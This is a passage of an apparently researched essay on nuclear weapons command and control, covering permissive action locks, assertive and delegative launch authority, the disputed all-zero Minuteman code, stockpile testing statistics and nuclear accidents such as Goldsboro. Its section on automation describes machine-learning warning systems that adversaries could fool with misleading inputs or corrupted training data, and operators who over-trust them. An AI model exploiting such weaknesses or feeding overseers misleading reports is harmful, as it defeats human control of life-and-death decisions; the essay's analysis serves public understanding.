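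The available hardware was simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily get a combination lock over the socket for the plug needed to arm them. For short-range missiles and the eight-inch artillery shell, crews would store the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be stationed far forward. The narrowest option he priced covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost $2.9 million and be complete by June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest option, which would cost $23.4 million and be complete in August 1964.

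In practice it took much longer. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no links, and installing them took another two years. As late as 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

Wiesner also considered whether locks would reduce readiness. He believed they were too simple to make a weapon less reliable, but the code to open them might not arrive. He argued that this should rarely matter, because any unit that could receive a launch order could receive the code with it. If that wasn't good enough, headquarters could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the previous levels of readiness and control. A lock therefore restrains only people who do not have the code, and a government can change how much restraint it provides without changing the hardware.

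Sandia's engineers also cautioned that a system for controlling weapons remotely might let an enemy disable much of the force, for instance by subversion. A failure in the system that distributes the codes could disable hundreds of weapons, while a jammed lock disables only one. Strategic Command keeps separate figures for its crews and for weapon reliability, and codes and procedures affect the figure for crews. The Nautilus Institute concludes that the overall probability of a launch order succeeding is unknown.

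Later locks were harder to defeat but left authorized crews less room for error. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists locks ranging from four-digit switches to a twelve-digit model. A thief with enough time could try all 10,000 four-digit codes, so designers made the weapon lock after too many wrong entries. That limit can also lock out an authorized crew that mistypes the code under fire.

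Locks can also improve readiness. Sandia's engineers argued that more safety could make a higher state of alert tolerable. The armed forces eventually accepted PALs partly because they could spread locked weapons across Europe in a crisis, making the arsenal harder to destroy, without giving up control of it. The Navy relied for decades on procedures that involved most of a submarine's crew instead. Its submarines were at little risk of capture and were hard to reach by radio, so a lock that needed a code from shore might have prevented an authorized launch.

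### Assertive and delegative control

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, described two ways of dealing with it in *Guarding the Guardians*. Under assertive control, civilian leaders keep the authority and means to use nuclear weapons to themselves and accept that some valid orders may not get through. Under delegative control, they give military commanders more freedom, so that the weapons can still be used after an attack on the capital, and accept a greater risk of unauthorized use. PALs with centrally held codes are a tool of assertive control.

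President Eisenhower's advance delegation is the clearest American case of the delegative kind. In 1957 he authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without a further order, and by 1960 they had received written instructions. One condition was that the urgency of the situation left no time for a presidential decision, and Feaver and Geers took the title of their study from this clause. Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack would kill him or cut his communications before he could respond, and without delegation an enemy could have paralysed the whole force by destroying one city.

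The drawback of this delegation was that any of several officers could now start a nuclear war on his own judgment. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him of this in January 1961, but Kennedy left the delegation in place. The following year he ordered the locks for Europe. His government was using both kinds of control at once, so Feaver's terms fit particular arrangements better than whole administrations.

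The two policies could also conflict. Wiesner's case for the locks assumed that communications would work, whereas Eisenhower's delegation was meant for when they failed. A commander with advance authority but no code would have had permission to fire weapons that he could not arm. A government can centralize the legal authority to use a weapon without centralizing the physical ability to use it, or the reverse.

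Missiles kept ready to launch on warning of an attack are less likely to be destroyed on the ground, but their crews and the President have only minutes to find out whether the warning is true. According to the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a general on President Carter's national security staff, advised dropping the option of launching while under attack, but the government ignored his advice. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch".

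Assertive control also weakens once a war begins. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the President authorizes any use. After a first limited strike, commanders need flexibility, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows just when the government most wants to avoid escalation. Neither kind of control restrains the President, whose order makes a launch authorized. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) argued for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause, and to protect one whom advisers were rushing into retaliation.

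### The disputed eight zeros

Bruce Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the locks on the Minuteman force in the 1960s. Blair claimed that the locks existed but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to 00000000 because it feared the real codes would not be available in a war.

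The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the Air Force had used an eight-zero code from 1962 to 1977. The Pentagon answered that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with a more precise version of the claim. He wrote that until 1977, the missiles would not accept the launch command unless crews set a panel in the launch centre to eight zeros before turning their keys. Every crew knew the number. He cited a 1973 Minuteman manual in support.

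Blair's account of the panel seems more likely, though the public record does not settle it. He had first-hand experience and a technical manual to support his account, and the Air Force offered only a one-sentence denial. Both accounts could be true if the denial meant only that nobody ever unlocked a missile with the zeros in a real launch, but in that case the Air Force avoided the committee's question, which was about the code itself.

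In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied permissive action links (PALs), argued that Blair had confused them with use control systems. A PAL sits inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier, while a use control system governs the missile or aircraft that carries the warhead. Bellovin argued that PALs were meant to deal with the capture of weapons and had nothing to do with American launch officers. His distinction is correct, and Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials in August 1963 were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on Minuteman. But Bellovin overstates the point about motive. Wiesner's list included unauthorized use by American troops, and Kennedy chose the option that locked American as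 well as allied weapons.

If Blair is right, Minuteman had the equipment for assertive control, but in practice control was delegative. Every crew could open the lock, though none had the authority to launch on its own. Only the two-person rule, the second crew and personnel screening then prevented a launch without orders. Bellovin was not surprised by the all-zero code, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction of locks or procedures might prevent the use of its weapons.

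### How force size pulls the two halves apart

The always requirement applies to the force as a whole and tolerates some failures, while the never requirement applies to every weapon separately. If a country has 400 missiles and 1% of them fail to launch when ordered, it loses the use of about four and can still deter an attack with the rest. If one of the 400 launches without authority, the result is a catastrophe, even if the other 399 work correctly.

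Adding missiles therefore helps meet the "always" half of the requirement and makes the "never" half harder to meet. Suppose planners want at least 390 missiles to work, and each missile has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an unauthorized launch. The example uses an invented failure rate and launch risk, and assumes that failures are independent.

| Missiles | Chance that at least 390 work | Chance of an unauthorized launch in 30 years |
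|---|---|---|
| 390 | 2% | 11.0% |
| 395 | 79% | 11.2% |
| 400 | 99.7% | 11.3% |
| 800 | almost 100% | 21.3% |

The first ten extra missiles raise the chance of having enough from near zero to near certainty, and they barely change the risk of misuse. The next 400 add almost nothing to that chance and nearly double the risk. A country that cares about both requirements should stop adding missiles soon after it has a modest surplus.

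In the same example, suppose a lock makes unauthorized launch ten times less likely but raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%. With 400 missiles, the chance that at least 390 work falls to about 82%. Ten more missiles bring it back above 99.9%, and even with them the lock cuts the 30-year risk of an unauthorized launch to about 1.2%. In a large force, a few spare missiles can therefore make up for the locks' lower reliability, as long as the locks fail independently. Extra missiles don't help if the codes never reach anyone or an attack cuts off the only person who may give the order, because these common-cause failures disable every missile at once. Eisenhower's delegation and Strategic Air Command's reported zeros were both responses to the risk of such a failure.

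### What automation changes

Automation can strengthen either half of the requirement. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected that machines could relay launch orders more reliably when communications were damaged and identify threats faster. They also noted that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them, a form of assertive control. But automated systems that follow fixed rules often perform badly in situations nobody planned for, and uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles could be hacked or slip out of control. They thought machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, since an adversary can fool such systems with misleading inputs or corrupted training data.

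Their main prediction was that the countries most worried about losing their ability to retaliate would accept the most risk. The force-size example suggests one reason. A country with ten vulnerable missiles has none to spare for the sake of restraint, so it is more likely to want a system that launches faster, or without waiting for a leader who may be dead.

The Soviet Perimeter system was an early attempt to automate the delegation of launch authority. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how it worked by most accounts, though experts disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack, the system would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. A machine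 would therefore have judged whether the conditions for delegation had been met, a decision Eisenhower's scheme left to an officer.

An automated warning system based on machine learning would have the extra weakness of being trained on simulations, since, as Horowitz points out, there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from. He also worries that governments would then cut the number of officers who could recognize a false warning, or that the remaining officers would trust the machine too much. He cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A human in the decision chain is therefore a weaker safeguard if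 that person sees only what the machine reports.

Horowitz acknowledges that armed forces want systems that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so both have reasons to be cautious. Faster detection could also give a president more time to think. Too little trust in AI could be dangerous as well, if officers ignored a system that correctly identified an alarm as false. He expects the greatest danger early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. He also concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear operations. If AI speeds up conventional warfare, leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision, and may return to launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance.

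Governments have responded mainly with statements. In a 2022 working paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control of nuclear use. That year, the US Nuclear Posture Review promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia, which has said it is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, joined neither the working paper nor the agreement.

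The American promise covers the information that reaches the President as well as the order to use nuclear weapons. An agreement that covered only the decision to use them would let a country automate its early warning almost completely, as long as a person gave the final order. Horowitz names human involvement in early warning as a possible subject for further agreement, because even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war neither intended.

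## How an unused arsenal is shown to work

Locks, codes and launch authority determine who can use a nuclear weapon, but engineers must also show, without a war, that it would work. They take warheads apart, fly missiles with no nuclear material on board, and simulate explosions on computers. The United States also exploded warheads underground in Nevada until 1992. It then built a programme called stockpile stewardship to assess its warheads without explosive nuclear tests.

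### Sampling the stockpile

The oldest part of the programme is surveillance, in which technicians draw warheads at random from the stockpile and inspect them. Sandia Lab News described an annual draw of 11 weapons from each of nine types, about 100 in all. Engineers run the electrical and mechanical systems of some of these weapons in the laboratory and look for damage from handling, ageing or poor manufacture. They convert others into flight-test units by replacing the nuclear material with instruments and inert metal. The armed forces then drop or launch these units, and the instruments record whether each part worked.

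Technicians can fully test almost every part of a warhead in this way, including the radars, batteries, detonators and conventional explosive. The exceptions are the plutonium pit and the thermonuclear second stage, together called the core physics package. *Managing the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Civiak, 2000) reports that technicians reassemble most of the sampled warheads, but take apart the core of about one warhead of each type a year for detailed examination. Civiak, who had overseen the weapons budget at the White House, wrote the report for Tri-Valley CAREs, a California group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

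A yearly sample of eleven warheads is small, but it is enough to catch a common fault. If a share d of the warheads has a defect, a random draw of n warheads misses it with probability (1 − d)^n. Sandia's stated standard is a 90% chance of drawing at least one defective weapon when 10% of the weapons have the defect. The chance is 69% after one year and 90% after two.

| Share of warheads with the defect | Chance of catching it in 1 year (11 warheads) | In 2 years (22) | In 10 years (110) |
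|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 43% | 68% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 67% |

These figures assume a large stockpile, a random draw and a defect that a technician would recognize. They also assume that the share of defective weapons stays the same, whereas defects from ageing spread.

A defect in 1% of warheads could easily escape notice for ten years. This hardly matters for the always requirement, since a large force can spare one warhead in a hundred. But the same inspections provide almost no evidence that the never requirement is met. Even at 100 warheads a year, it would take about 30,000 years of inspections without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million.

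Evidence about the core builds up far more slowly. About ten years of inspections yield ten cores of one type, and if all ten are sound, that rules out only a defect present in more than about 26% of that type's cores. Engineers who are more confident than that are relying on physics and past explosions.

### What inspectors have found

GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 1996 that the programme had tested about 14,000 weapons, systems and components since 1958 and documented more than 2,400 findings. Over half of these were "significant", meaning that inspectors had found either a defect, which is any observable anomaly, or a failure, which would stop the weapon from working as intended. Inspectors found failures in about 1.3% of the tests, or roughly 180.

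The 1.3% figure is not the chance that an American warhead is a dud, because it covers dozens of designs over almost forty years and combines tests of single components with tests of whole weapons. It includes faults that engineers later repaired, which makes it too high for the weapons that remained. It also leaves out whatever nobody could test, which may make it too low.

In *Stockpile surveillance*, a review by staff of the three weapons laboratories, Johnson, Keller and colleagues (1996) found that every weapon type expected to be in the stockpile in 2000 had had problems, and that these affected nuclear as well as nonnuclear parts. They expected more problems as the weapons outlived their design expectations.

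Civiak emphasizes instead how early the problems appeared. Most were found in warheads less than four years old, the majority were design faults, and nearly all were outside the core. He cites a 1993 Sandia study that found no weapon retired mainly because of age. Another study he cites estimated that fewer than 2% of warheads would fail in their first thirty years, even without inspection or repair.

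*Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* reports that defects have accumulated at less than 1% per quarter century. Extrapolating that rate gives a lifetime of more than two thousand years, but the article warns against doing so because the calculation uses no information about the materials. Small changes might add up nonlinearly, causing a part that has worked for forty years to fail suddenly.

Inspections also have to take place on time, because a late inspection, like a late proof test, gives a hidden fault longer to spread. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996) found the Department of Energy behind schedule on flight tests and on both kinds of laboratory test. Some facilities had suspended testing, and officials had not approved the safety studies that other tests needed.

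### The Polaris warhead

The W47 was the warhead of Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Its designers at the Livermore laboratory needed explosive tests to make it one-point safe, but the United States observed a moratorium on testing from 1958 to 1961. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), they therefore added a mechanical safing device. Unclassified histories describe it as a wire of neutron-absorbing material that filled the hollow pit until a motor pulled it out during arming. With the wire in place, the warhead could not produce a significant yield, in an accident or in war.

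Other weapons already had such devices, and the designers were confident in this one. But chemical corrosion set in, and when technicians sampled warheads from the fleet, the mechanism in many failed to complete its arming operation. Miller and colleagues, who were senior Livermore staff, say that "a large fraction" of the W47 warheads would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. Popular accounts often put the share at three-quarters, but the Livermore report gives no percentage, so that figure is best treated as an unconfirmed estimate.

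Engineers found no practical way to repair the mechanism, so they replaced the warhead's primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest, with one that was one-point safe by design. The laboratory exploded a warhead to certify the change.

A part added to meet the never requirement had caused the always requirement to fail. The failure could not be seen on patrol, and extra missiles would have been a poor remedy because the corrosion affected the whole type.

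The W47 was also the warhead in the only American test of a complete nuclear missile system. In May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris across the Pacific, and its warhead exploded as planned. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, so most of the warheads could still have been duds. Surveillance is much better at finding such a fault. If half the warheads had been defective, a random sample of 11 would have missed the problem about once in 2,000 times.

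Inspection did not reveal everything wrong with the W47, however. Technicians saw corrosion of the nuclear material during maintenance, but the laboratory needed an explosive test to learn how much was acceptable. A separate test, which exposed parts to the effects of a nuclear explosion, showed that the primary was vulnerable to conditions it might meet near an enemy's missile defences, which no inspection of a healthy warhead would have revealed.

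### Missile flights as samples

A warhead also needs a missile that flies. Trident II, which American and British submarines carry, has the longest modern launch record. After four launches off Florida in September 2025, the US Navy counted 197 successful launches. If there had been no failures, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

But 197 counts only the successes, and calculating a failure rate requires the total number of attempts. Some early development flights failed in 1989. In June 2016 a missile from the British submarine HMS *Vengeance* went off course, and in January 2024 one from HMS *Vanguard* fell into the sea close to the submarine after its first stage failed to ignite. Adding only the two British failures gives a failure rate of 2 in 199, or about 1%, with an upper limit of about 3%. That is still a very good record for a large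 rocket.

Pooling the launches may hide a difference between the two navies. Britain test-fires a missile only every few years, and its two failures came on consecutive launches. If each launch had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of two particular launches both failing would be 1 in 10,000. That is a reason to look for something specific to British submarines or procedures, though anyone who searches a long record for odd patterns will find some. The Ministry of Defence said the 2024 fault was specific to that event and had no implications for the wider system. That may be correct, but the public cannot read the investigation that would justify dropping the failure from the sample.

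A test flight is also easier than a wartime launch. The crew knows that a launch is coming, ships have cleared the area, and technicians have fitted the missile with instruments and a device to destroy it if it strays. Nobody is jamming communications or attacking the base. A missile design could pass a hundred such tests and still have a weakness that only a nuclear attack would expose.

To test a land-based Minuteman missile, the Air Force usually takes one from its operational silo, ships it to California and launches it from a test silo at Vandenberg. In March 1965 it did launch a Minuteman from an operational silo in South Dakota, but with only about seven seconds' worth of propellant. Attempts at Grand Forks, North Dakota, beginning in 1966, failed. A full-range flight from an operational silo would carry a missile over American towns, and in the 1970s Congress refused to fund a plan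 for such flights from Montana. The test record is therefore much stronger for the missile than for the operational silo, its wiring and its crew.

### The yearly assessment

In 1993 the President and Congress directed the Department of Energy to maintain "high confidence" in the weapons without underground tests. The resulting programme consists of surveillance, experimentation, computation and production, according to *Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2001), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, has run the programme since 2000.

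Experiments and computer models now partly replace nuclear test explosions. In a hydrodynamic test, engineers detonate the conventional explosive around a metal that substitutes for the plutonium and study how it implodes. Other experiments measure how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. The results go into computer models, which scientists also check against data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests. Civiak describes the department's ultimate goal as a simulation of the whole explosion from basic physics, without factors that can be adjusted to produce the right answer. He doubts that maintaining existing weapons requires such a simulation.

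In a yearly assessment, the directors of the weapons laboratories use this evidence to advise the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who report to the President on whether the stockpile remains safe and reliable. The laboratories prompted the requirement for this assessment in 1995. Before then, officials assumed that a certified warhead stayed reliable until somebody found a problem.

This moved the burden of proof in the direction the Drell panel had recommended for safety. Civiak objects that the laboratories use the yearly exercise to justify research on problems nobody has observed. He has a point about incentives, since the people who judge whether the stockpile needs more science also receive the money for it. But the older assumption also had a weakness, because the W47 was a certified warhead with no known defect in its safing device until somebody sampled it.

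By 2000, GAO was reporting that the programme sought to keep weapons well beyond their minimum design life, in buildings that often dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The programme also could not hire enough skilled technicians and scientists. Assessing weapons without exploding them depends heavily on such people, because someone has to decide whether a crack or a discoloured part matters.

### Whether confidence needs explosions

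Miller and colleagues argued for nuclear testing in 1987, when the United States still exploded warheads regularly. One-third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a nuclear test had revealed the problem. Specialists had thought each weapon was adequately tested when it entered service.

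Their most persuasive example is the W80, a warhead for cruise missiles. Los Alamos had tested it extensively, including with nonnuclear tests at the lowest temperature it might encounter, and had found no problems. Just before deployment, the laboratory exploded one at that temperature. The primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the second stage. Without that explosion, the designers would have declared the warhead sound.

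Radioactive ageing caused a wider failure in the 1960s. An aged W45 and an aged B43 bomb each gave half the expected yield, and the same sensitivity affected seven designs in all. This was a common-cause failure across types that were supposed to back one another up. Designers changed their maintenance procedures, and Miller and colleagues thought a repeat was much less likely, but they warned that modern warheads still shared explosives, detonators and other features.

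Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), he found that problems with 14 older designs had little if any relevance to the stockpile at the time, which in his view justified high confidence. A related Livermore paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had not been adequately tested before they entered service. On this reading, the moratorium cases are evidence against deploying untested designs, but not much evidence about warheads that have already passed their tests.

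The W52 fits that reading well. After two accidents in 1959 killed six people at Los Alamos, designers changed its explosive during the moratorium, relying on calculation and nonnuclear tests. When they exploded the new version, it gave only a fraction of its intended yield. The W80 fits less well, because its designers had already carried out successful nuclear tests.

Civiak adds that surveillance, rather than explosive testing, found the vast majority of stockpile problems. This is compatible with the Livermore figures, which cover only the serious cases that needed a nuclear test. A National Academies study weakens another argument for testing. In the last decade of testing, the government exploded about one stockpile weapon a year to confirm confidence in the stockpile, but all but two were newly produced, so the tests checked production and revealed very little about aging.

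Explosive testing never provided statistical confidence either. Miller and colleagues say that a weapon usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and service life, and that doing enough tests to be statistically meaningful was impossible. Ten successful explosions would set the same weak limit on the failure rate as ten sound cores. At the two to four explosions a year that Civiak considered for a return to testing, giving nine weapon types ten tests each would take more than twenty years. Explosions did check the designers' understanding, and a single surprise like the W80 was enough to show that it was wrong.

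Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how far the warheads will depart from successfully tested designs. Civiak prefers to replace parts only when inspection shows that they have degraded, and then with copies as close as possible to the originals. Miller and colleagues reply that exact copies are impossible, because suppliers close, regulations change and no specification records everything a factory worker knows. They cite the W68, the warhead of the Poseidon missile. Surveillance showed that its explosive was decomposing, so Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive it had tested years before. When the rebuilt version was tested, its yield was acceptable but lower than expected, and the designers could not explain why.

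Livermore's authors also predicted that expertise would begin to decay within three to five years of a test ban. The laboratories have continued to vouch for the stockpile for far longer than that. This is only partial evidence against the gloomier forecasts, because the laboratories vouch for the weapons without the nuclear tests that could prove them wrong.

The current dispute is about plutonium ageing. NNSA wants to replace old pits with new ones. In August 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists said in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* that the agency had tried to withhold the unclassified summary of a study of ageing by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. According to the Union, which has criticized the agency's case for new pits, the full study casts doubt on the claim that ageing makes new pits urgent.

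On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant explosions or missile flights, and the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for explosive tests. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. On Wright's interpretation, the order changed little because the armed forces and the laboratories were already doing such tests.

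Resuming explosive testing would have a drawback that surveillance does not. Civiak rated it the best of his five options for reliability, tied with regular remanufacture, but the worst for arms control because it would encourage other countries to develop their weapons further. Russia and China have each exploded fewer warheads than the United States, so they might learn more from a new test.

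## The accident record of nuclear arsenals and what it can prove

Inspections, missile flights and computer models mainly show whether a nuclear weapon would work. Some of the evidence about its safety comes from real accidents. Since 1950 American nuclear weapons have burned in aircraft fires, sunk in the ocean and fallen onto farmland, and none has produced a nuclear explosion. Defenders of the arsenal attribute this record to the safeguards, while critics attribute much of it to luck.

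### The official list

The standard account is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, which government researchers compiled in the winter of 1980–81. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013), the department prepared it because a Titan II missile had exploded in its Arkansas silo in September 1980. It describes 32 accidents, often called "Broken Arrows", from 1950 to 1980, and the official count has not risen since. Every explosion in these accidents came from fuel or conventional explosive.

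The researchers counted an unexpected event as an accident if it led to any of the following:

- a launch or use of a nuclear-capable weapon system, by accident or without authority, that could risk starting a war;
- a nuclear detonation;
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a nuclear weapon or one of its radioactive parts;
- radioactive contamination;
- the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon or radioactive part, including a deliberate drop from an aircraft in trouble;
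- a public hazard, "actual or implied".

The definition covers some events that could not have ended in a nuclear explosion. In 16 of the 32 accidents, no complete weapon was present, usually because the nuclear capsule was not inside the bomb. In March 1956, for instance, a B-47 bomber disappeared over the Mediterranean with two capsules on board but no bombs. Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control* (2013), gives the same count in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023).

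The researchers also left out some events, such as a 1966 incident in Florida, which they classed as a "significant incident", one step below an accident. A nuclear warhead came off a Navy Terrier missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out that the list also omits four launch accidents with Thor rockets at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the department told the press about at least two of them at the time.

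Schlosser told Drollette about a fire at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961. An F-100 fighter dropped its fuel tanks during engine start, and the burning fuel engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's conventional explosive could detonate. The official list includes a similar fire on an F-100 at a Pacific base in 1959, even though the capsule was nowhere near the aircraft, so the definition doesn't explain why Lakenheath is missing from the list. Schlosser says it was left out because accidents abroad were easier to hide, and both governments denied that this one had happened.

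Schlosser obtained a much longer government list, a 225-page Defense Department document that records about 1,000 accidents and incidents, many of them trivial, between July 1957 and March 1967. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, had never seen it until he showed it to them. Yet as early as 1959 a Sandia study had called for a channel to report all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

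Some of the unlisted events were potentially more dangerous than many on the official list. In the spring of 1960, handlers unloaded a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 atomic bomb from a Navy aircraft. The bomb's firing unit was already charged, so the energy for the detonators was stored inside the weapon. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

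Outsiders know far less about nuclear weapons accidents in other countries. Britain's Ministry of Defence has released a list of about 20 mishaps with British weapons between 1960 and 1991, including a lorry that slid off an icy road in Wiltshire in 1987. There is no public Soviet or Russian equivalent of the American list, and most of the known Soviet cases are submarine losses. K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three nuclear missiles, K-219 sank near Bermuda in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube, and *Komsomolets* sank in the Norwegian Sea in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. In 2011 the Russian submarine *Yekaterinburg* caught fire in dock. Officials said it had no weapons on board, but the Russian press reported that its missiles were still in place.

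### Five events and the safeguards that held

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of up to 3.8 megatons. As it broke up, it pulled the safety pins and arming rods out of both bombs, as a crew would have done in a deliberate attack.

In the first bomb, a battery and a 42-second timer started. The parachute opened, and a pressure switch closed as the bomb descended. The timer ran out and started the high-voltage battery, and the crush switch in the nose closed when the bomb hit the ground. But a switch inside the bomb was still set to "safe", so the high voltage never reached the unit that fires the detonators. The second bomb's parachute did not open, and it hit the ground after 12 to 15 seconds, before its timer could finish. Its switch showed "armed" when excavators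 dug it up, but the impact had turned the indicator and broken the contacts that would have carried the current.

Five years later, on January 17, 1966, a B-52 and its tanker collided during refuelling over Palomares, Spain. Of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs, one fell on land without exploding and another sank in the sea, where the Navy recovered it in April. The conventional explosive in the other two detonated on the ground and scattered plutonium. Crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. There was no nuclear yield because the explosive did not detonate evenly around the core. The one-point safety rule of 1968 was written to cover this situation.

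On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice seven miles from the runway at Thule, Greenland. According to the official summary, fire destroyed all four bombs. Other accounts add that their conventional explosive detonated. The warheads' resistance to an uneven explosion again prevented a nuclear yield. The four-month cleanup removed 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris.

On the evening of September 18, 1980, a repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It bounced into the missile and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring 21. Searchers found the warhead intact. It had received no arming signal, and its explosive had not gone off. The warhead was the missile version of the B53 bomb, which Sandia's experts had already named as one of four weapons needing "time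 urgent" attention because of concerns about accidental detonation.

In August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and the warheads went without proper guard for about 36 hours until a ground crew there discovered them. The incident doesn't count as an accident under the official definition, because nothing burned, leaked or went missing for good. The records and inspections had all failed, one after another. The switches inside the warheads were intact, but they weren't tested because the aircraft did not crash.

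### How close Goldsboro came

In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who ran Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. WWNO's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reported on the memo after Schlosser obtained it. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had said that a nuclear explosion was averted by "the failure of two wires to cross".

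Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, calls such claims unfounded hysteria. He argues that the switch could not turn to "arm" unless two crew members used the aircraft's control system to send the bomb a specific voltage and current for a specific time, which nobody had done.

Maggelet describes the normal procedure correctly, but the breakup of an aircraft can move parts that are supposed to move only on purpose, as it did with the pins and rods. The switch was an old 28-volt type, and Jones thought a short circuit could credibly have reached the arming wire. The National Security Archive notes that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and a Sandia engineer later put the number of inadvertent operations at more than thirty. Nobody has published how often the switch stayed safe when something else went wrong, so we can't calculate the probability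 of a failure at Goldsboro from these incidents.

Counting the steps that remained before an explosion is also a poor way to measure the danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some accounts give the bomb four safety switches and others six, but the number matters little because one structural failure defeated nearly all of them together. The switch that held was the only safeguard the break-up did not happen to trigger. Goldsboro was therefore a near miss, although it is impossible to say whether the chance of an explosion was one in ten or one in a thousand.

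Stevens recalls that before the crash, Sandia had designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident, and installation kits were already on their way. After the crash, the Air Force withdrew all bombs of this type from deployment until it had installed the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking whether the armed forces had installed such improvements.

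### Airborne alert

The Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule bombers were all part of airborne alert, a policy of keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. The policy served the always requirement but greatly increased exposure to the accidents that the never requirement forbids.

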